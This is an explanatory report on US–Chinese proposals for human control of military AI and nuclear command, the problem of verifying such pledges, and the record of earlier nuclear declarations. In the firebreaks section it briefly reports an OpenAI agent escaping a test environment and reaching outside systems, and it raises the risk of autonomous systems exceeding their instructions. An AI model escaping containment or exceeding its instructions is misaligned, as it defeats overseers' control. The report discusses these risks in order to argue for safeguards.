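About two weeks before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, Brookings, an American think tank, published proposals for the American and Chinese governments in *Advancing human control of military AI*. Melanie Sisson, a senior fellow at Brookings, wrote from an American perspective, and Tianjiao Jiang, an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote from a Chinese one. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The Straits Times reported what each proposed.

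| Author | What Washington and Beijing would each do |
|---|---|
| Sisson | Give humans sole authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other's nuclear command or strategically important infrastructure |
| Jiang | Agree on a shared definition of "meaningful human control" |
| Jiang | Accept red lines: AI may not independently decide to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems |
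| Jiang | Protect critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare |
| Jiang | Set up a military hotline for AI incidents |

Sisson is concerned that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might then be unable to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered. Her rule would also help protect human control on the other side, which such an attack could remove.

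Jiang wants a shared definition so that the two governments cannot use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. The hotline he proposes is for cases where automated systems react to each other faster than people can intervene. One government could use it to tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation before the other treated it as deliberate.

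In his May 2026 paper, Jiang had asked for more, including that the leaders reaffirm the Lima principle and that their officials compare definitions of human control and the measures that maintain it. He also proposed that the two countries explore a commitment not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command at all, including by corrupting its data. Under the September proposals, a person could still order such an attack. In his own reply to Sisson, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggested an intermediate pledge that neither country would use AI to interfere with the other's nuclear command, whoever gave the order.

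The May paper also proposes that China and the United States first agree not to deploy uncrewed nuclear weapons in disputed areas, including the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, and later seek a worldwide ban. For other nuclear-armed states, Jiang suggested that China talk to Pakistan and the United States talk to India.

Both authors ask the same of each government, but the burdens would probably differ. Jiang describes Chinese concern about "left-of-launch" operations, in which the United States would disable missiles before an enemy could fire them, partly by cyberattack. A rule on attacking nuclear command might therefore constrain Washington more. The hotline would require more of Beijing, which left the existing line unanswered in 2023.

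### Objections

The hotline has the most obvious weakness, because Jiang wants it for automated exchanges that may move too fast for people, yet people would have to answer it. Carla Freeman's account of the existing line suggests that a Chinese reply could take days. Duty officers might be able to say sooner that an incident was still under investigation, if Beijing authorised them in advance to do so. AI could also fake the messages. Kahl therefore wants both governments to promise not to imitate each other's communications, and to agree on ways to verify voices and texts.

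Sisson's rule is narrower and easier to apply, but a rule about authority does not stop a malfunction. It would help only if governments also kept their systems technically unable to begin such an attack without a person. The term "strategically important infrastructure" also needs a definition, and a victim would struggle to prove that no human had ordered the attack.

Sun thinks the two countries should build on the principle they already share "rather than rushing into substantive military dialogues", because nuclear secrecy and mutual distrust make deeper co-operation hard. That is a reason not to negotiate a detailed definition now, though he favours unofficial talks on the subject.

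Neither the US nor the Chinese government had endorsed the proposals when The Straits Times reported on them. Trump has warned that broad restraints on AI could give China an advantage, while Beijing suspects that Washington uses technology controls to preserve American dominance. In *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, the European think tank cep doubts that Western states can defend rules on meaningful human control without further conditions, and calls for commitments that other states can verify.

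Jiang concedes in his May paper that his measures "fall far short of ideal credible and verifiable assurances", but argues that doing nothing would deepen mutual fear. The two governments have not publicly taken up his request for a shared definition, and according to Trump, he and Xi did not discuss definitions in Shenzhen.

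## Could anyone tell if a pledge were broken?

Even if governments agreed on what human control means, they would have little ability to check whether others were keeping their pledges. The US commission that recommended the pledges acknowledged this in 2021. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*, countries may have no way to verify human control of nuclear weapons. A government that kept its pledge also could not easily prove it to a suspicious rival.

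Missiles are much easier to check. Satellites photograph silos, submarines and bomber bases. Until New START broke down, American and Russian inspectors could visit each other's bases up to 18 times a year, partly to count the warheads on a missile they had picked. A government that wanted many more missiles would need factories, transport and test flights, and somebody would probably notice. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that such checks are strong because they rely on physical measurements, which trained experts can repeat and compare with an objective standard. No similar measurements exist for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all specialists would accept.

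A technician can alter the software in a secret command system without moving any equipment, and restore the old version before a visitor arrives. Detargeting, the promise not to keep missiles aimed at another state, had the same weakness because crews could quickly reload the targets.

### What a breach would look like

The clearest breach of the Lima sentence would be an active system that could order a nuclear strike without any person choosing to, and it could look just like a system that complied. In Perimeter, for example, a few people in a bunker make the final decision, according to former Soviet officers. If Russia replaced their approval with an automatic signal, it would break its own 2026 promise of "decisive human involvement", but the bunker, sensors and rockets would look the same from space.

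The 2022 promise covers "all actions critical to informing and executing" the decision to use nuclear weapons, so a government could breach it gradually, at a stage well before the decision itself. A headquarters might begin with ten analysts who check a program's warnings, reduce them to two, and eventually tell those two to pass on anything the program marks as certain. Nobody could name the day human control ended, and the government could say that checking the warnings was never critical.

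Outsiders already have trouble judging how much control people exercise over conventional weapons. One press account described operators of Project Maven, the Pentagon's target-identification program, agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." In the New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state, writes that he cannot judge this criticism from outside, and that for all he knows the software has simply made the operators much better at their work. The speed of approval alone does not show whether a crew thought about the decision.

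The width of a pledge affects how easily a government could hide a breach and how easily it could dispute one. If someone discovered a machine with launch authority, few people would dispute that it broke the Lima principle, but a government could limit knowledge of such a machine to a small group. Automating the assessment of warnings would involve more offices, contractors and staff, so word would be more likely to get out, but the accused government would have a better chance of arguing that it had done nothing wrong.

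Either kind of breach might become visible only in a crisis. On an ordinary day, a program that can launch without approval behaves the same as one that cannot, because neither launches anything. Governments might also start relying on doubtful software during the crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023) describes a table-top exercise sponsored by the US State Department. Participants were wary of many of the AI tools they were offered but were willing to leave them on during the simulated crisis, partly to measure their accuracy. A rival would have only hours or minutes to detect such a change. Even a nuclear explosion would not show whether a person had ordered the launch.

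### The evidence outsiders have

Public and secret sources can sometimes expose a breach. They are much worse at showing that a government is keeping its pledge, because nobody can observe the absence of a program.

Doctrine shows who is supposed to decide. India, for example, has announced that only the political council of its Nuclear Command Authority can authorise nuclear use, while an executive council supplies information for the decision. That announcement would remain accurate even if software wrote everything the executive council supplied. Doctrine is useful mainly for revealing changes, because a government that deleted such a rule would raise questions.

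Statutes are stronger evidence, because officials who ignore them risk their careers and legislators can question officials about them under oath. In 2023 members of the US Congress introduced bills to ban federal spending on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Congress did not pass them, and the policy statement it adopted the next year has no such ban. A funding ban would have let auditors cleared to see secret programmes check for prohibited spending.

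**Budgets and contracts** can reveal that a government is buying AI for its nuclear forces, and from whom. Su and colleagues mention work by OpenAI and Microsoft at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, that is meant to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials. This shows that AI companies work with the nuclear establishment, but it is not evidence about how launch decisions are made. China and Russia publish far less, so budgets and contracts reveal more about the United States than about its rivals.

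Outsiders can learn from **testimony and interviews** what officials are willing to disclose. In February 2025 the British defence ministry told the House of Lords that research to "identify, understand, and mitigate" the risks of AI in sensitive applications was under way, which confirmed its interest but no particular use. Sergei Karakaev, the Russian missile commander, was more informative in December 2024, acknowledging that his forces were introducing AI to automate some routine operations. Experts can piece together a general picture from such remarks. Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, interviewed for War on the Rocks' *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), concluded that nuclear operations were a lower priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, though work continued on uses such as protecting nuclear command from cyberattack. One small secret project could contradict this judgment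 about priorities.

During exercises, foreign armed forces can watch bombers take off and listen to radio traffic, but they cannot tell from this whether an officer made a choice or followed a recommendation on a screen.

Leaks have produced some of the best evidence, but late. Former officers gave the fullest public accounts of Perimeter only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov handled in 1983 also stayed secret for years. Former insiders can describe how people actually behaved, which isn't found in doctrine, but their accounts may be out of date or impossible for others to confirm.

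**Intelligence** could provide proof in time to act on it, if an agent or an intercepted message revealed how a command system worked. A government that learned of a breach this way might keep quiet to protect its source. Hacking into the system to check would be dangerous, because the victim may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack. Su and colleagues cite a dialogue between Chinese and American experts that counted cyber espionage against nuclear command among the risks to stability.

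A government might want others to believe it had automated a launch when it had not. Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing* reports on research by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. They presented more than 100 sitting British MPs and over 1,000 members of the public with a scenario in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. Some read that people would control the strike, and others that an automated system would launch it on detecting intervention. MPs who read the automated threat were about 9% more likely to support abandoning Estonia's defence. The effect was moderate, and most participants' views did not change, but it gives a government a reason to bluff, so apparent evidence of a broken pledge could be deliberately misleading.

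### What researchers propose

Because full verification is out of reach, most proposals are for confidence-building measures, in which rivals show each other something about their forces or intentions without proving everything. Any such measure requires a state to give up some secrecy to reassure its rivals. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, describes the center's workshop on verification for states, which covered this trade-off.

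The mildest proposal, in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), is for states to voluntarily share their national principles for human control and notify each other of exercises that involve autonomous systems. It is modelled on the Vienna Document, under which European states and their partners exchange military information and give advance notice of large conventional manoeuvres.

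Briefings would go further and cover how people approve each step. *Reducing Nuclear Risks* (Williams, 2026), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes that states without nuclear weapons start the process. They would pay a non-governmental organisation to collect public information on how nuclear-armed states manage the risks of new technology, and use it to draft a voluntary reporting form. The nuclear powers would then report on their procedures at briefings and NPT meetings. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) proposes independent audits as well as regular reports from military officials. An audit would be much more useful than a report, but Kimball does not explain who could be both independent and cleared to see a nuclear command system.

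Specialists could also meet to discuss how AI systems fail and how to test them. Participants in the State Department exercise thought that better testing makes an adversary's warning system more reliable, which lowers the risk of war for everyone, but that sharing too much of one's own test procedures could help the adversary improve its weapons.

Other proposals would put barriers between AI and a launch. Kimball calls for automated "firebreaks" inside command systems to block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. The firmest barrier would be physical separation, with no connection between AI and launch equipment. The European Leadership Network commentary supports layered firebreaks partly because an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment in 2026 and reached outside systems. It says the escape shows that assurances about a model's behaviour are not enough, but does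 not show that an AI could break into nuclear command.

| Measure | What it would reveal | Secrets at risk | Could a state fake it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of doctrine | What each side means by human control | Few, as plans and targets can stay out | Easily, since practice can differ from the text |
| Briefings on approval procedures | Who must approve each step, and what happens if they do not answer | Whom an enemy should kill or deceive, and how long a launch takes | Yes, though a false account is harder to sustain over years of questions |
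| Expert talks on failures | Which faults engineers worry about and how they test for them | Weaknesses an enemy could exploit | Partly: hiding failures is easy, inventing convincing ones is harder |
| Notifications of exercises and incidents | That an event is planned or was accidental | Few for exercises; for incidents, a fault at a bad moment | Silence is easy, but satellites may contradict a false notice |
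| Physical separation, with inspection | Whether AI has a connection to launch equipment at the places inspected | The layout of the command system | Yes, with a hidden link or by reconnecting the system later |

Only the last of these would give an inspector something physical to check. It is also the one countries are least likely to accept, because inspections would show a rival where to attack. Without inspection, separation is still a good safeguard for the country that adopts it, but its rivals have to take it on trust.

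A government can also check its own system for breaches. In 2022 the United States conducted a fail-safe review, an examination of its safeguards against unauthorised or mistaken nuclear use. The European Leadership Network commentary recommends repeating such reviews as AI spreads, to test whether anyone could corrupt the data and whether people can still override automated processes. A review would be especially useful for checking the 2022 promise, because a government could break it without its leaders knowing. Other states could learn something from the review's list of questions, though little from an announcement that it had gone well.

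### Could technology do the checking?

Some researchers hope to verify software without exposing it. Participants in the State Department exercise suggested one method, the zero-knowledge review, which uses mathematical proofs to show that a program has some property. A government might prove, for example, that its warning software had passed an agreed test. But the proof would not show that the program it submitted was the one running in the bunker, or that no other program existed.

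*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), a study of how states have checked nuclear agreements, concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. This conclusion applies to AI developed on thousands of specialised chips, which fill large buildings that a rival can find. But a program that recommends a nuclear strike could run on far less equipment inside an existing headquarters.

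Another idea is to attach tamper-resistant devices to the hardware. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes devices that only report what a system does from devices that enforce a rule. A government could switch off a reporting device and break its commitment at any moment. Reporting might still work if both sides wanted the checks and each could stop its own in reply, but if a device stopped reporting during a nuclear crisis, it could frighten the other side into acting. An enforcing device would give a firmer guarantee, but a government would have to trust foreign-approved hardware not to block a legitimate launch, which no nuclear power seems likely to do. The study calls the military use of such devices speculative and leaves open whether engineers can translate arms control commitments into rules that a device can check. "Human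 control" would be hard to check because a device might record that an officer pressed a button but not whether the officer understood the warning.

### The Perry World House project

In November 2026 Perry World House, a global affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, launched a project to find measures on AI and nuclear weapons that governments might accept. In its opening paper, Perry World House (2026) argues that the treaty-based arms control of the superpower era is unlikely to work among three nuclear rivals with unresolved disputes, and that AI may offer a better opening. The pledges so far are political statements, and the paper notes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow a machine that launches nuclear weapons by itself but have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

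The paper attributes AI's military effects more to organisations than to individual models, since armed forces gain an advantage by building a technology into their training, doctrine and routines. An inspector who examined only the model would therefore miss that officers had stopped questioning it, so briefings on procedure might reveal more than access to code. Routines are easy to misdescribe but harder to change in secret, because a new one requires training many people who may later talk.

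Perry World House also thinks people overstate some obstacles. AI changes quickly, but armed forces adopt it slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. Because much of the technology comes from private companies, some of the standards and tests that govern it are already public, and negotiators could refer to those more easily than to classified programmes. Two governments could, for instance, each promise to apply the same published test to their warning software, though each would still have to trust the other's report of the result.

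The project pays particular attention to what Beijing might accept, which could rule out the more revealing measures. China told the United Nations in 2025 that it rejected a uniform standard of nuclear transparency. Notifications require less openness than briefings, but the Shenzhen declaration left out even the advance notice of missile launches that officials had reportedly discussed.

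## What did earlier leaders' declarations on nuclear war achieve?

Governments were making nuclear promises that nobody could check decades before they made any about AI, and the results varied widely. The best-known is Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's joint statement in 1985 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Two years later, they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. The five powers repeated the statement in January 2022, but within two months Russia had invaded Ukraine and was making nuclear threats. Promises to detarget missiles and not to use nuclear weapons first are closer parallels to a pledge of human control, because a government can break them without visibly changing its weapons.

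### How the sentence reached Geneva

Reagan used the sentence as early as 17 April 1982, in a radio address (Reagan Library, 1982), but later accounts date it to other speeches. George Shultz, his secretary of state, recalled that it came from the January 1984 State of the Union address (The Foreign Service Journal, 2016). Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, traced it to Reagan's November 1983 speech to the Japanese parliament (*The Canonical Affirmation*, Arms Control Wonk, 2019).

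In his 1982 radio address, Reagan was speaking mainly to Americans and Europeans who were protesting against his nuclear policies, and he told them, "I'm with you." His administration's talk of fighting a long nuclear war had caused a political backlash, according to *Protracted Nuclear War* in Air & Space Forces Magazine. But a month before the address, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger had signed secret guidance that embraced the idea of such a war, and the planning continued. The historian Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats Reagan's declaration as part of a change in the administration's rhetoric. The head of the US Information Agency was pleased to report that audiences responded to Reagan's apparent sympathy for their fears.

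The sentence therefore began partly as public relations, but Reagan seems to have believed it. According to Hunt and Reynolds, in *Geneva, Reykjavik, Washington, and Moscow, 1985-1988*, many of his advisers thought he could never have brought himself to order a nuclear strike. In the 1984 address he told the Soviet people that it was the only "sane policy, for your country and mine". By then he knew that a NATO exercise the previous November had alarmed Moscow. He repeated the sentence to Soviet listeners shortly before he met Gorbachev in Geneva on 19 November 1985.

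The Soviet side wanted a joint statement from the meeting. The American government was too divided to prepare one, mainly over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for missile defences. Weinberger opposed the meeting itself, and Shultz managed to leave him behind in Washington. Shultz writes in his memoirs, *Turmoil & Triumph*, that he had no authority to negotiate a text until the second day. Officials who had fiercely attacked the idea of a statement while in Washington then wanted to join the team drafting it overnight.

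The talks stopped that evening when Soviet negotiators demanded concessions on civil aviation in return for a cultural agreement. Shultz blamed Georgi Kornienko, a deputy foreign minister, and confronted him at dinner in front of both leaders. An interpreter heard Gorbachev tell Kornienko, "We don't go back on our agreements." The drafters resumed at midnight and had almost finished by 6 a.m.

Shultz records arguments about whether to have a statement and about aviation and exchanges, but none about the sentence on nuclear war, which he says came straight from an earlier Reagan speech. Reagan had been saying it for three and a half years, so he gave up nothing by agreeing to it. Gorbachev had more reason to value it. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute at George Washington University, he had hoped that Reagan would reaffirm the unratified SALT II treaty on strategic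 weapons and accept a reading of the 1972 treaty on missile defence that would have ended SDI. He got neither, but he did get the sentence and a promise that neither side would seek military superiority. Back home, he repeatedly stressed the anti-war part of the statement. The Soviet parliament called the understanding "extremely important", according to a translation held by DTIC, the Pentagon's library of technical documents.

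### Did the sentence lead to the 1987 treaty?

The sentence was one line in a longer document, published by the Reagan Library (1985), in which the two governments also agreed to speed up their negotiations on nuclear and space weapons. They endorsed the idea of halving strategic arsenals and called for an interim agreement on intermediate-range missiles, which could reach targets across Europe. Reagan and Gorbachev also agreed to visit each other's capitals but set no dates.

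In October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on deep cuts to nuclear weapons at a meeting in Reykjavik, but Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) to laboratories, and Reagan refused. Early in 1987, Gorbachev stopped making a deal on intermediate-range missiles conditional on limits to SDI. In Washington that December, the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which their countries destroyed almost 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. Their joint statement repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and said that their meetings in Geneva and Reykjavik had laid the basis for concrete steps.

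Some later accounts give the sentence much of the credit for later arms control. According to the European Leadership Network's *A nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought*, the Geneva statement "paved the way for vital arms control treaties". Shultz said the leaders' use of the sentence began the reduction in the number of nuclear weapons, though he had organised the drafting and had reason to think well of the result. Krepon gave it less credit. He thought that Reagan's first use of the sentence abroad had changed nothing, that sceptics began to take notice when Gorbachev joined him, and that the two leaders convinced people only when they acted on it.

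Hunt and Reynolds barely discuss the sentence in their account of Geneva. They emphasise the personal trust the leaders established there and the economic pressure on Gorbachev, whose country was spending 20 to 30 per cent of its GDP on the military. They also stress the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, which strengthened his wish to abolish nuclear weapons.

The order of events also counts against the stronger claims. In November 1981, before he is known to have used the sentence, Reagan proposed eliminating intermediate-range missiles. In January 1985, ten months before Geneva, the two governments agreed to resume arms talks. The sentence did not settle Gorbachev's main worry, which was that SDI could help the United States strike first. He argued this at Geneva and was still trying to restrict SDI a year later. The sentence may have helped him persuade colleagues that Washington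 did not expect to win a nuclear war, which would have made cuts look safer. His emphasis on it at home fits that explanation, but he could equally have stressed it because he had little else to show for the meeting.

### How the five powers came to repeat it

Krepon wrote that by 2019 the Trump administration had "great difficulty" repeating the sentence because its officials feared that doing so would weaken deterrence. According to *NPT Nuclear-Weapon States Reject Nuclear War* (Bugos and Masterson, 2022), China proposed a joint declaration of the principle when the five powers met in 2020, but the United States balked.

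The American position changed under Joe Biden. He and Vladimir Putin reaffirmed the sentence in Geneva on 16 June 2021, and Putin and Xi Jinping did so twelve days later. Russia then suggested that all five powers adopt it. A Russian Foreign Ministry spokeswoman described Russia as the initiator, according to *Nuclear war to prevent, arms race to avoid* (2022), an article from PIR Center, a Moscow research institute. China could also claim some credit, since it had made the proposal a year earlier.

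The five had planned to present their statement at the NPT review conference, due to open on 4 January 2022. When the pandemic delayed the conference, they published it anyway on 3 January. The leaders affirmed the sentence and called avoiding war between nuclear-weapon states one of their "foremost responsibilities", according to the official American text, the White House's *Joint Statement by the United Nations Security Council Permanent Members* (2022). They added that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, "should serve defensive purposes, deter aggression ...".

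The previous October, NTI, which had been drafting possible commitments for the conference, had made a more demanding proposal that the five promise to let the principle guide their "rhetoric, doctrines, policies, postures, and actions" and set up a working group on reducing risk. The leaders promised to keep seeking diplomatic ways to avoid confrontation but did not create a working group.

Beatrice Fihn of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons accused the five of writing a "nice" statement while spending billions on new weapons. Andrey Baklitskiy, a Russian specialist, thought it was banal for them to say that nuclear war is bad, but that it would be worrying if they could not say even that.

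### Did the 2022 statement fail?

Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, 52 days after the statement. That morning Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences greater than any in its history. Three days later he ordered Russia's nuclear forces into a "special mode of combat duty". In September, as he prepared to annex four Ukrainian regions, he said that Russia would use all available means to defend its territory and that he was not bluffing.

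The statement arguably failed. One of the five leaders who had agreed that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes then used the threat of them to shield an invasion. The United States broke off the strategic stability talks it had begun with Russia after the June 2021 summit, and in 2023 Russia suspended its participation in New START. The statement was meant to reduce tension between the nuclear powers, but their relations became worse than they had been for decades.

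It is less clear whether Russia broke its word. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so the invasion was not a war between nuclear-weapon states. Russia could also argue that it was preventing a larger war by deterring NATO from joining in. Only a nuclear war would clearly breach the statement that such a war "must never be fought", and the statement does not mention threats.

The case for the January 2022 statement is that it gave other governments a standard that Russia had accepted. In July, France, the United Kingdom and the United States cited it against Russia in their working paper. Russia reaffirmed the statement at the start of November. Later that month, according to the White House, Biden and Xi repeated that a nuclear war should never be fought and opposed the use or threat of nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Two days later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes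 Russia, declared such use or threats "inadmissible".

Putin's endorsement of the statement helped critics of his nuclear threats, since Moscow could not dismiss the statement as a Western invention. But they could have condemned the threats without it, by pointing out that nuclear weapons had not been used in war since 1945. Russia in turn accused the Western powers of abandoning the statement, and no court or inspector existed to decide between the two sides.

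Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine, but this is weak evidence that the statement restrained it. Putin may have seen little military benefit in using them, or feared the American response or the loss of Chinese support. Trump, Xi and Putin repeated the sentence in Shenzhen in November 2026. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association told Reuters this was "positive" but added, "We need much more than rhetoric."

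### Detargeting: a promise that takes seconds to undo

Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced on 14 January 1994 that they would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries by 30 May. In their declaration, quoted on the Federation of American Scientists page *Mutual Detargeting* (1998), they presented this as the end of an era in which the two countries ran their nuclear forces every day as adversaries. Britain and Russia reached a similar agreement that February, and the United States and China did so in June 1998.

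The promise can be undone in "seconds to minutes", according to FAS. Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer who became a specialist in nuclear command, described how in testimony to a congressional subcommittee, *Russian Nuclear Policy and the Status of Detargeting* (1997). He said the Russian armed forces had put their missiles on a "zero flight plan" but left the wartime targets in the missiles' memory. One order from Moscow over a computer network could restore the targets in ten seconds, and American missiles could be ready just as quickly.

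Supporters argued that detargeting would make an accidental launch less dangerous. That was partly true of American missiles, which would have landed in the ocean after a mistaken launch, but Blair told the subcommittee that a Russian missile would automatically return to its main wartime target. In 1998 Clinton went further than most supporters and said that the agreement with China would completely eliminate the prospect of an accidental launch, according to Diamond's *Sino-U.S. Summit Yields Modest Advances in Arms Control Agenda*. Detargeting changes where a missile goes but does not prevent it from being launched by accident.

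The two governments did not arrange any verification, so nobody outside Russia could be sure what its forces had done. In June 1997 a member of the US House of Representatives proposed requiring the president to certify whether the United States could verify Russian detargeting, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1998* (1997). A few weeks earlier, Yeltsin had surprised a NATO ceremony in Paris by appearing to offer to remove the warheads from missiles aimed at the alliance's members. His aides explained that he meant to remove only the targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) 'Detargeting' Pledge* (1997). Removing warheads would have been a large concession, since crews need far longer than ten seconds to put them back and satellites might see the work.

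Defenders also valued detargeting as a symbol of better relations, but its symbolic value depended on those relations continuing. The five powers reaffirmed their detargeting commitments in January 2022, when Russia had already massed troops on Ukraine's border. A government can keep repeating a promise like this in almost any political conditions, because it can retarget its missiles in seconds and other governments cannot tell whether it has.

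### Promises of no first use

The Soviet Union pledged at the United Nations in June 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. The pledge suited the Soviet Union because its military alliance, the Warsaw Pact, had more troops and tanks in Europe than NATO, which relied on the threat of using nuclear weapons first to make up the difference. If both sides had made the pledge, NATO would have given up much more. The Soviet bloc also used the pledge as propaganda. Bretschneider, in an article attacking the US Strategic Defense Initiative, cited it as proof that the Soviet Union was no danger and complained that the United States had not made the same promise.

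After the Cold War, researchers found Warsaw Pact plans for early and heavy use of nuclear weapons in Central Europe. Two of the most famous, a Czechoslovak war plan of 1964 and Polish maps from a 1979 exercise, are older than Moscow's no-first-use pledge and so cannot show that Moscow broke it. East German military papers are more relevant, because German officials who studied them after reunification reported that the alliance had continued to rehearse early nuclear strikes in the 1980s. This does not prove bad faith, since armed forces often practise things their leaders may never order, and exercises commonly assume that the enemy is about to strike. Some retired Soviet officers also said that their planning by then put more weight on fighting without nuclear weapons. But the papers do show that the Warsaw Pact still prepared for first use after the pledge, so NATO governments were prudent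 not to rely on it.

Russia abandoned the pledge in its military doctrine of November 1993. Blair attributed the change to the collapse of Russia's conventional army, which left the country needing nuclear weapons to compensate for its weakness, as NATO once had. The following year Russia, which wanted good relations with neighbouring China, agreed with it that neither would use nuclear weapons first against the other. The two countries put this narrower promise into a treaty in 2001.

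China's own pledge has lasted much longer. On the day of its first nuclear test, in October 1964, it promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time or under any circumstances", and it has not withdrawn that promise. For decades its forces fitted the policy. China had at most a few hundred weapons and is thought to have stored most warheads apart from the missiles, which would make a surprise first strike difficult. Outsiders could at least partly observe the size of the arsenal and how the missiles were kept, so they did not have to rely only on China's word.

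No crisis has yet severely tested China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and foreign governments have doubted that it would hold if an enemy were destroying China's nuclear forces with conventional weapons, or in a war over Taiwan, which Beijing regards as its own territory. In 2005 a Chinese general, Zhu Chenghu, told journalists that China would have to respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked Chinese territory with conventional missiles. The Chinese government described this as his personal view. China has since built hundreds of missile silos and many more warheads, so its forces are now weaker evidence that it will keep the pledge. The buildup does not show that China intends to strike first, because a country worried about losing its weapons in an attack would also want more of them.

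### What the more successful declarations had in common

| Declaration | Follow-up talks | Backing at home | Shared interest | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's no first use, 1964 | None that led other powers to join, except Russia | Every Chinese leadership since | Little with Washington; more with Moscow | Still in force, though doubted |
| Soviet no first use, 1982 | None that brought NATO to join | Strong while Soviet conventional forces were | None, as NATO relied on first use | Russia dropped it in 1993 |
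| Reagan and Gorbachev, 1985 | Arms talks and three more summits | Both leaders, against resistance from some officials | Fewer missiles and less danger | INF Treaty, 1987 |
| US–Russian detargeting, 1994 | None on verification | Both presidents; doubts in Congress | Showing that the Cold War was over | Reversible in seconds |
| Five powers, 2022 | No new working group | Leaders, with little sign of wider interest | A calm NPT conference | No change in forces |

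Of the five declarations, the Geneva statement was followed most quickly by a treaty cutting nuclear weapons, and it had all three advantages. Negotiations were under way, and the leaders had agreed to meet again. They were willing to overrule officials who disagreed, as Gorbachev did at dinner in Geneva. Both wanted fewer missiles, for different reasons. Reagan's reputation as an anti-communist also made it difficult for conservatives to accuse him of weakness, and in 1988 the US Senate approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5.

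None of these advantages guarantees success. Biden and Putin followed their 2021 declaration with talks, which ended when Russia invaded Ukraine. A pledge can also succeed without follow-up talks, if success means that a government keeps its word. China has maintained its no-first-use policy for six decades, though it has not persuaded most of the other nuclear powers to adopt it.

Five cases are too few to separate these influences, and they are not independent. Russia repeated earlier commitments in 2022, and the five leaders borrowed their main sentence from 1985. Leaders who already want an agreement are also more likely to issue a declaration, hold talks afterwards and win support at home, so a declaration may be a sign of coming progress without contributing to it. The history of the borrowed sentence supports this. Reagan said it alone from 1982 to 1984 without any agreement, he and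 Gorbachev said it before and after the INF Treaty, and the five powers said it shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine. The words hardly changed, so the differences in outcome must have come largely from the circumstances.

That does not rule out a smaller effect in 1985. Historians could search Soviet records for discussions in which officials gave the Geneva sentence as a reason to accept cuts they would otherwise have resisted. Gorbachev's public praise for the sentence is not enough evidence, because he had good reasons to praise it whether or not it had changed anyone's mind.

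## Can a promise that costs nothing to make still matter?

On its own, a promise that costs nothing to make can change what two governments do only if each prefers to keep it when it trusts the other to do the same. When a government gains from breaking its word whatever its rival does, the promise needs other support, such as a risk of exposure, a law or officials' belief that breaking it would be wrong. Economists have studied the role of trust with simple games, some of which students have played for money. Political scientists have paid more attention to the other kinds of support.

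### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call such a promise cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996) describe in *Cheap Talk* as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages that may affect the listener's beliefs". The pledges of human control fit this description closely. A sentence in a readout costs nothing to publish, no court enforces it, and outsiders can do little to check it.

An insincere government can make a pledge as easily as a sincere one, but Farrell and Rabin think listeners shouldn't ignore all such messages, because their credibility depends on whether the speaker has a reason to lie. They imagine an employer who must give a new worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be unhappy in the wrong job, she will describe her ability truthfully and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays more and nobody can monitor her work,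 she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so the employer learns nothing from the claim.

When everyone would make the same claim, Sally needs a costly signal, one that an insincere sender would not find worth imitating. The economist Michael Spence's classic example is education, which can reveal ability if less able people would find a degree too hard to earn.

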